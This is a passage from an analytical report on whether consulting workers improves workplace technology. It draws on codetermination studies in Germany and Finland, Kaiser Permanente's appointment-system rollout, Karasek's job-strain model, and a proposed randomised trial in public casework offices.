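A manager might also respond to these results by offering token control. If a county let screeners move a risk score by one point out of 20, it might win most of the goodwill without letting them stop a pointless investigation. Workers' frequent use of a tool after consultation is therefore poor evidence that they influenced it, and the agency would need to show what they changed.

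### Worker representatives in German and Finnish firms

Laboratory tasks last minutes, and the Harwood study had a few dozen participants. The best evidence on effects over years and across thousands of firms comes from laws on codetermination, the European practice of giving workers a formal part in running a company. Workers' representatives may sit on the company's board or on a works council.

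A 1994 change in German law created a natural experiment. Until then, all stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. The government dropped the rule for corporations founded after 10 August 1994, unless they grew beyond 500 employees, but kept it for older ones. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared corporations founded shortly before and after that date. They also checked for the same differences among limited liability companies, which the change did not affect.

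The board seats had no detectable effect on pay, and *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) rules out wage effects larger than about 4%. Firms with worker representatives had slightly more capital per worker, although opponents of codetermination had predicted that firms would invest less because workers would take the returns. The three economists' 2021 summary for the Cato Institute also reports no evidence of lower revenue or employment.

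Finland's reform is more relevant to consultation because it gave workers a voice with little formal power. From 1991, workers in firms with at least 150 employees had a right to representation in management decisions. Most firms that acted on this right set up an advisory council. In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024) compared firms just above and below the threshold, before and after the law.

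| Outcome | Estimated effect | Strength of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | About 7% higher | Moderate, with a plausible range from under 1% to nearly 14% |
| Workers leaving involuntarily for unemployment or other non-employment | 2 percentage points lower, a fall of about 14% | Fairly strong, but during a severe recession |
| Workers moving to another employer | 0.7 points lower | Could easily be chance |
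| Workers' own ratings of job quality | 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations higher | Borderline |
| Sickness absence | No effect | Strong |
| Profit margin | No effect | Strong |

The productivity gain fits the idea that managers learn something useful when they have to listen to workers. Workers did not become much more attached to their jobs, although supporters of worker voice often expect them to. A second reform in 2008, which extended workplace representation to smaller Finnish firms, had more limited effects.

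Findings elsewhere are mostly small or mixed. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) cites a survey of 30 studies of German board representation, of which ten found that it improved firms' performance, eleven found no effect and nine found harm. Recent studies of German works councils are more favourable and associate them with higher productivity and fewer people leaving. But workers choose whether to elect a council, so these studies have the same problem as the imaginary survey of 100 agencies. The paper also examines ten national reforms in Europe and finds no clear effect on wages, productivity growth or strikes, though its country-level estimates are imprecise.

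Laws that give workers seats on company boards have small effects, possibly because they give workers little authority. Workers' representatives are usually a minority on the board, so shareholders can outvote them. Fewer than 5% of workers' representatives on Finnish boards thought they could influence company strategy. Many European workers also have informal influence already, and sectoral agreements settle much of their pay, which leaves less for a representative to change.

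We can infer little about a strong right from the small average effect of a weak one. A staff council that can refuse its consent to a monitoring tool has more power over that tool than a Finnish advisory council, so it could do more good or more harm. Board members also rarely discuss which headings a case note should have. These studies are better evidence that worker representation doesn't ruin organisations than evidence about how to choose software.

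### Service quality in Kaiser's clinics

Few studies measure whether involving staff in a particular piece of software improves the service people receive. One of the best, *Technological Change at Work* (Litwin, 2010), examined a new appointment system at Kaiser Permanente's clinics around Portland, Oregon. Under the old system, clerks often couldn't see when a doctor was free, so they passed callers to a medical assistant. Patients who missed the assistant's return call had to start again.

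Kaiser took 15 to 20 frontline workers off their normal jobs to serve as "super-users", who learned the system first, trained colleagues and collected suggestions. Union coordinators took those suggestions to the team configuring the system. Staff pointed out that the clinics could not switch one at a time because many patients used several of them. They also asked for changes such as being able to leave the home phone number blank for patients who had only a mobile.

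All the clinics switched to the new system at the end of July 2005, but staff in some felt much more involved than staff in others. Litwin surveyed 396 staff and compared their answers with about 43,000 patient responses from 16 clinics over 35 months. In the main comparison, of 15 clinics, the system raised patients' satisfaction with the time they spent on the phone by 0.42 standard deviations. Where staff involvement was one standard deviation above average, the gain was 0.27 standard deviations larger, an increase of nearly two-thirds. Involvement had no measurable benefit by itself and seemed to help only in combination with the new system.

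If staff involvement helps mainly when an organisation is changing its technology, studies of ordinary periods would miss the benefit. This could explain why earlier research was inconclusive. A well-known 1979 review, which Litwin cites, concluded that participation may make workers more satisfied but doesn't reliably make them more productive.

The result is more credible than most because patients rated the service and workers rated their involvement, so one person's good mood could not affect both. Clinic managers also could not delay the switch until they felt ready. But well-managed clinics may still have involved their staff more and used the system better. Litwin also asked about involvement only in autumn 2007, two years after the switch, and staff in clinics where it had gone well may have remembered the process more favorably.

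It is also unclear what kind of involvement helped. Half of the eight survey questions were about help or training from a colleague, so a clinic could score well even if its staff had not influenced the design. But Litwin found a similar pattern when looking at the questions individually, which suggests that training was not the whole explanation. Even at Kaiser, with its formal partnership, only 15% of these workers had made a specific recommendation about the system. On average, they leaned slightly towards disagreeing that managers had asked affected staff for guidance.

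A more recent Kaiser survey supports the same conclusion but is much weaker evidence. The Labor Management Partnership reports that employees who were more involved in the company's unit-based teams rated workplace technology as more effective. The same people answered the questions about involvement and about technology, and keen employees may simply be more positive about everything. The partnership also has an interest in showing that its teams work.

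There is even less evidence on service quality in casework. The Colorado trial of a child welfare risk score randomised access to the tool but did not test whether involving staff had improved the tool. Pennsylvania says caseworkers' suggestions helped improve its benefits portal, but it has published no comparison. Nobody appears to have run a trial in which some social work or benefits offices consulted staff about an AI tool and others didn't.

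### Autonomy for the group and for the individual

A union can gain influence over a tool while each caseworker loses some discretion. Suppose a joint committee agrees on one template for every home-visit assessment. Social workers now have a say through their representatives, but one who used to start with the child's own words may have to start with a list of risk factors. The agreement may still be worth it if it stops managers from changing the template every month. A study that counted only committee seats would record more autonomy, even though social workers might report having less in their daily work.

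Research on worker representatives mostly concerns their influence as a group, and people disagree about how much they have. In a 2019 European survey cited by Jäger and colleagues, just under half of managers said worker representatives had moderate or great influence over working conditions. Only 30% of Finnish board representatives thought they could improve them. In Sweden, where local union representatives have stronger rights, 96% of managing directors said the representatives had large influence.

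Field experiments suggest that simpler ways of giving workers a voice can change how they feel. Harju and colleagues cite trials in Indian garment factories and Chinese manufacturing that used measures such as anonymous surveys. Workers became more satisfied and fewer of them quit. The effects in Finland were smaller, perhaps because Finnish workers already had shop stewards and better protection. Greater satisfaction does not necessarily mean more discretion, since workers can feel heard and still have no way to depart from a score.

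Studies of AI itself are mainly surveys and interviews. In 2022, the OECD surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in finance and manufacturing across seven countries. AI users whose employers consulted staff about new technology were more likely to report better performance and working conditions. This comparison can't separate the effect of consultation from that of having a good employer, and the surveys predate most use of generative AI.

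Bell (2022), in *AI and Job Quality*, asked call-centre agents in India, data annotators in sub-Saharan Africa and warehouse workers in the United States to keep diaries about the AI they worked with, then interviewed them. The workers appreciated some of the tools, but employers had often introduced AI in ways that left them less room for judgement and empathy. Bell concludes that involving workers early creates more opportunities to avoid such harm. The diaries are good evidence of the harm, but the study had no comparison group of workers who were involved from the start, so it can't measure how much early involvement would have reduced it.

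### When saved time makes a job worse

In 1979 the American sociologist Robert Karasek proposed the demand–control model of stress at work. Demands include the amount of work, its pace and conflicting instructions. Control is how much workers can decide about their own work and how much the job lets them use and develop their skills. Karasek argued that the combination of demands and control determines how a job affects workers.

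| | Low control | High control |
|---|---|---|
| High demands | High-strain job | Active job |
| Low demands | Passive job | Low-strain job |

A high-strain job is the most likely to make someone ill. An active job is also hard work, but the worker can learn from it and deal with problems in her own way. Many social workers would probably say they were promised an active job but have a high-strain one because of paperwork and caseloads.

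A transcription tool could improve matters or make them worse. Take an imaginary social worker with 20 families and a 37-hour week. Each family takes 1.25 hours a week of visits, calls and decisions, plus 36 minutes of writing. The tool cuts the writing to 15 minutes, including the time she spends checking drafts, and so saves her seven hours a week. If her manager then gives her four more families, her week looks like this:

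| | Before the tool | With the tool, 20 families | With the tool, 24 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits, calls and decisions | 25 hours | 25 hours | 30 hours |
| Writing and checking | 12 hours | 5 hours | 6 hours |
| Total | 37 hours | 30 hours | 36 hours |

With 24 families, she works an hour less than before, which is an improvement if you count only hours. But she now spends five more hours a week on the most demanding part of the job, and she is responsible for four more families who might have a crisis on a Friday afternoon. She has also lost some quiet hours of writing at her desk, which may have been tedious but gave her time to recover between visits.

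The worker may gain some control if she can edit the template and decide when to use the tool. But if software sets the headings and managers watch how quickly she approves each draft, she has higher demands and less control, which is the worst combination in Karasek's model.

The agency has a strong case for the extra caseload if the four families were on a waiting list, because they get a social worker sooner. But clients gain less if the social worker becomes too tired to notice things or leaves the profession. An agency would have to consider both effects, and how many of the new cases were emergencies, before deciding that it had used the seven hours well.

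Later research has fairly consistently linked both high demands and low control to poor mental health. It gives less support to the idea that control cancels out the harm from high demands. So giving staff a say over templates may not make up for a 20% larger caseload. Workers who want AI to improve their jobs need influence over staffing as well as software, but agencies seldom let them discuss staffing in design workshops.

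*Leading Change Together*, an account published by Kaiser's labour–management partnership, describes what happened to workers whose jobs disappeared when Kaiser moved to electronic health records. An agreement protected their employment and income, and they received career advice and retraining. Workers also helped design and test the new system. The partnership reports that everyone who wanted to stay ended up with a comparable or better job.

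If that account is right, worker involvement came with job security and money for training. The account therefore doesn't show what would happen if a county offered the meetings without the job guarantee.

The Finnish reform also provides some evidence on job security, since fewer people lost their jobs involuntarily. Neither case provides much information about pace or the mix of tasks, so an agency would have to measure these before and after introducing a tool.

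### Delay, and jobs protected at clients' expense

Critics make two arguments against worker involvement that should be tested separately. One is that consultation delays useful tools. The other is that workers will use their influence to protect existing jobs, even if spending the money differently would serve clients better.

Whether involving staff is worth a delay depends on how much it improves the tool. At Kaiser's clinics, more involvement was associated with a gain nearly two-thirds larger. Suppose involvement caused all of that difference and delays a tool by three months. The agency would lose three months of the normal benefit, then gain about an extra 0.64 of a month's benefit each month, making up the loss within five months of launch. If the true effect is only a tenth as large, making up the loss would take almost four years, and the agency may have replaced the software by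 then.

This is why the size of the effect matters so much, and why a best estimate from 15 clinics is unsatisfactory. A small improvement could justify a delay if it prevented a serious and lasting harm, such as a false record about a parent. A long consultation is much harder to defend for a tool that sends appointment reminders.

There is little sign that worker representation generally stops firms from adopting technology. Economists Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdín and Fabio Landini studied more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots. This association may not be causal, since large modern factories may tend to have both. In a Dutch survey cited by Jäger and colleagues, about 80% of managers thought workplace representation made no difference to efficiency and innovation, 10 to 15% thought its effect was negative,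 and 5 to 10% thought it was positive. Firms in Germany, Norway and Finland also don't seem to stay just below the size at which representation laws apply, as they might if the laws cost them a great deal.

The concern about protecting existing jobs has more support, though the evidence is mixed. Two studies found that workplace representation led firms in Finland and Germany to hire fewer people. Economists explain this as a conflict between insiders, who have jobs and representatives, and outsiders, who have neither. But another German study found that workplaces with works councils grew faster.

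In a benefits office, the outsiders include clients. Suppose software could safely replace three clerks who type in wage data, and the savings would pay for two more people to interview applicants. A committee of existing staff might block the change, especially if the clerks could not do the interviews. Applicants would then wait longer, and the committee would not have to answer to them as a group. But if the agency plans to return the savings to its budget, keeping the clerks may be better for applicants too. Researchers could not distinguish these two cases by measuring only jobs saved.

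A retraining guarantee like Kaiser's reduces the conflict because the clerks keep their income if they agree. But an agency that needs savings this year may not be able to afford it.

### From factories, firms and clinics to casework

Some of these results should carry over to casework better than others. Both students and online workers wanted some control over imperfect software, and social workers probably do too. The finding that involvement raises productivity is harder to transfer. Hourly output is a reasonable measure of a pyjama presser's work, but not of a caseworker's, because a caseworker could raise it by refusing everyone whose form has a mistake.

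Firms lose customers if their service gets worse, whereas a family on food assistance has no other benefits office to go to. So if worker representation leaves a firm's profits unchanged, that is some evidence that service to its customers didn't get worse. But an agency could balance its budget while treating clients badly, so it would need direct evidence from clients, including those it denied benefits.

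Kaiser's clinics are the closest comparison, since frontline staff there used software to help individual people who contacted them. But staff who configure a booking system can learn from its errors within a week, because they find out about a wrong booking when the patient turns up. Child protection workers often can't learn that quickly, because a mistaken decision to leave a child at home may look right for years.

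There are also reasons to expect larger effects in casework. Litwin cites research suggesting that involvement works best when frontline staff know things their managers don't, as caseworkers do from home visits. If European firms gained little because their workers already had informal influence, agencies that have never asked their caseworkers about software may have more to gain.

A state could test the effect of worker involvement without withholding a tool from any office. If it planned to give a new case-checking tool to 60 county offices, it could pick 30 at random, give their caseworkers two months to try the tool on old cases, and let each of these offices change its own settings. The other 30 would get the standard settings and the usual training. All 60 would start on the same day. Independent reviewers who did not know which group each office was in would then check samples of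 decisions, including refusals.

Even that trial would detect only fairly large effects. If the offices' error rates typically differed from the average by two percentage points, the state would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 1.4 points between the groups. If earlier error rates predicted later ones well, adjusting for them could lower the detectable difference to about 0.9 points. To detect a smaller benefit, several states would have to run the same trial and pool their results. The state should also measure caseloads and ask caseworkers about their control over their work, because the offices with the fewest errors might also be exhausting their staff.
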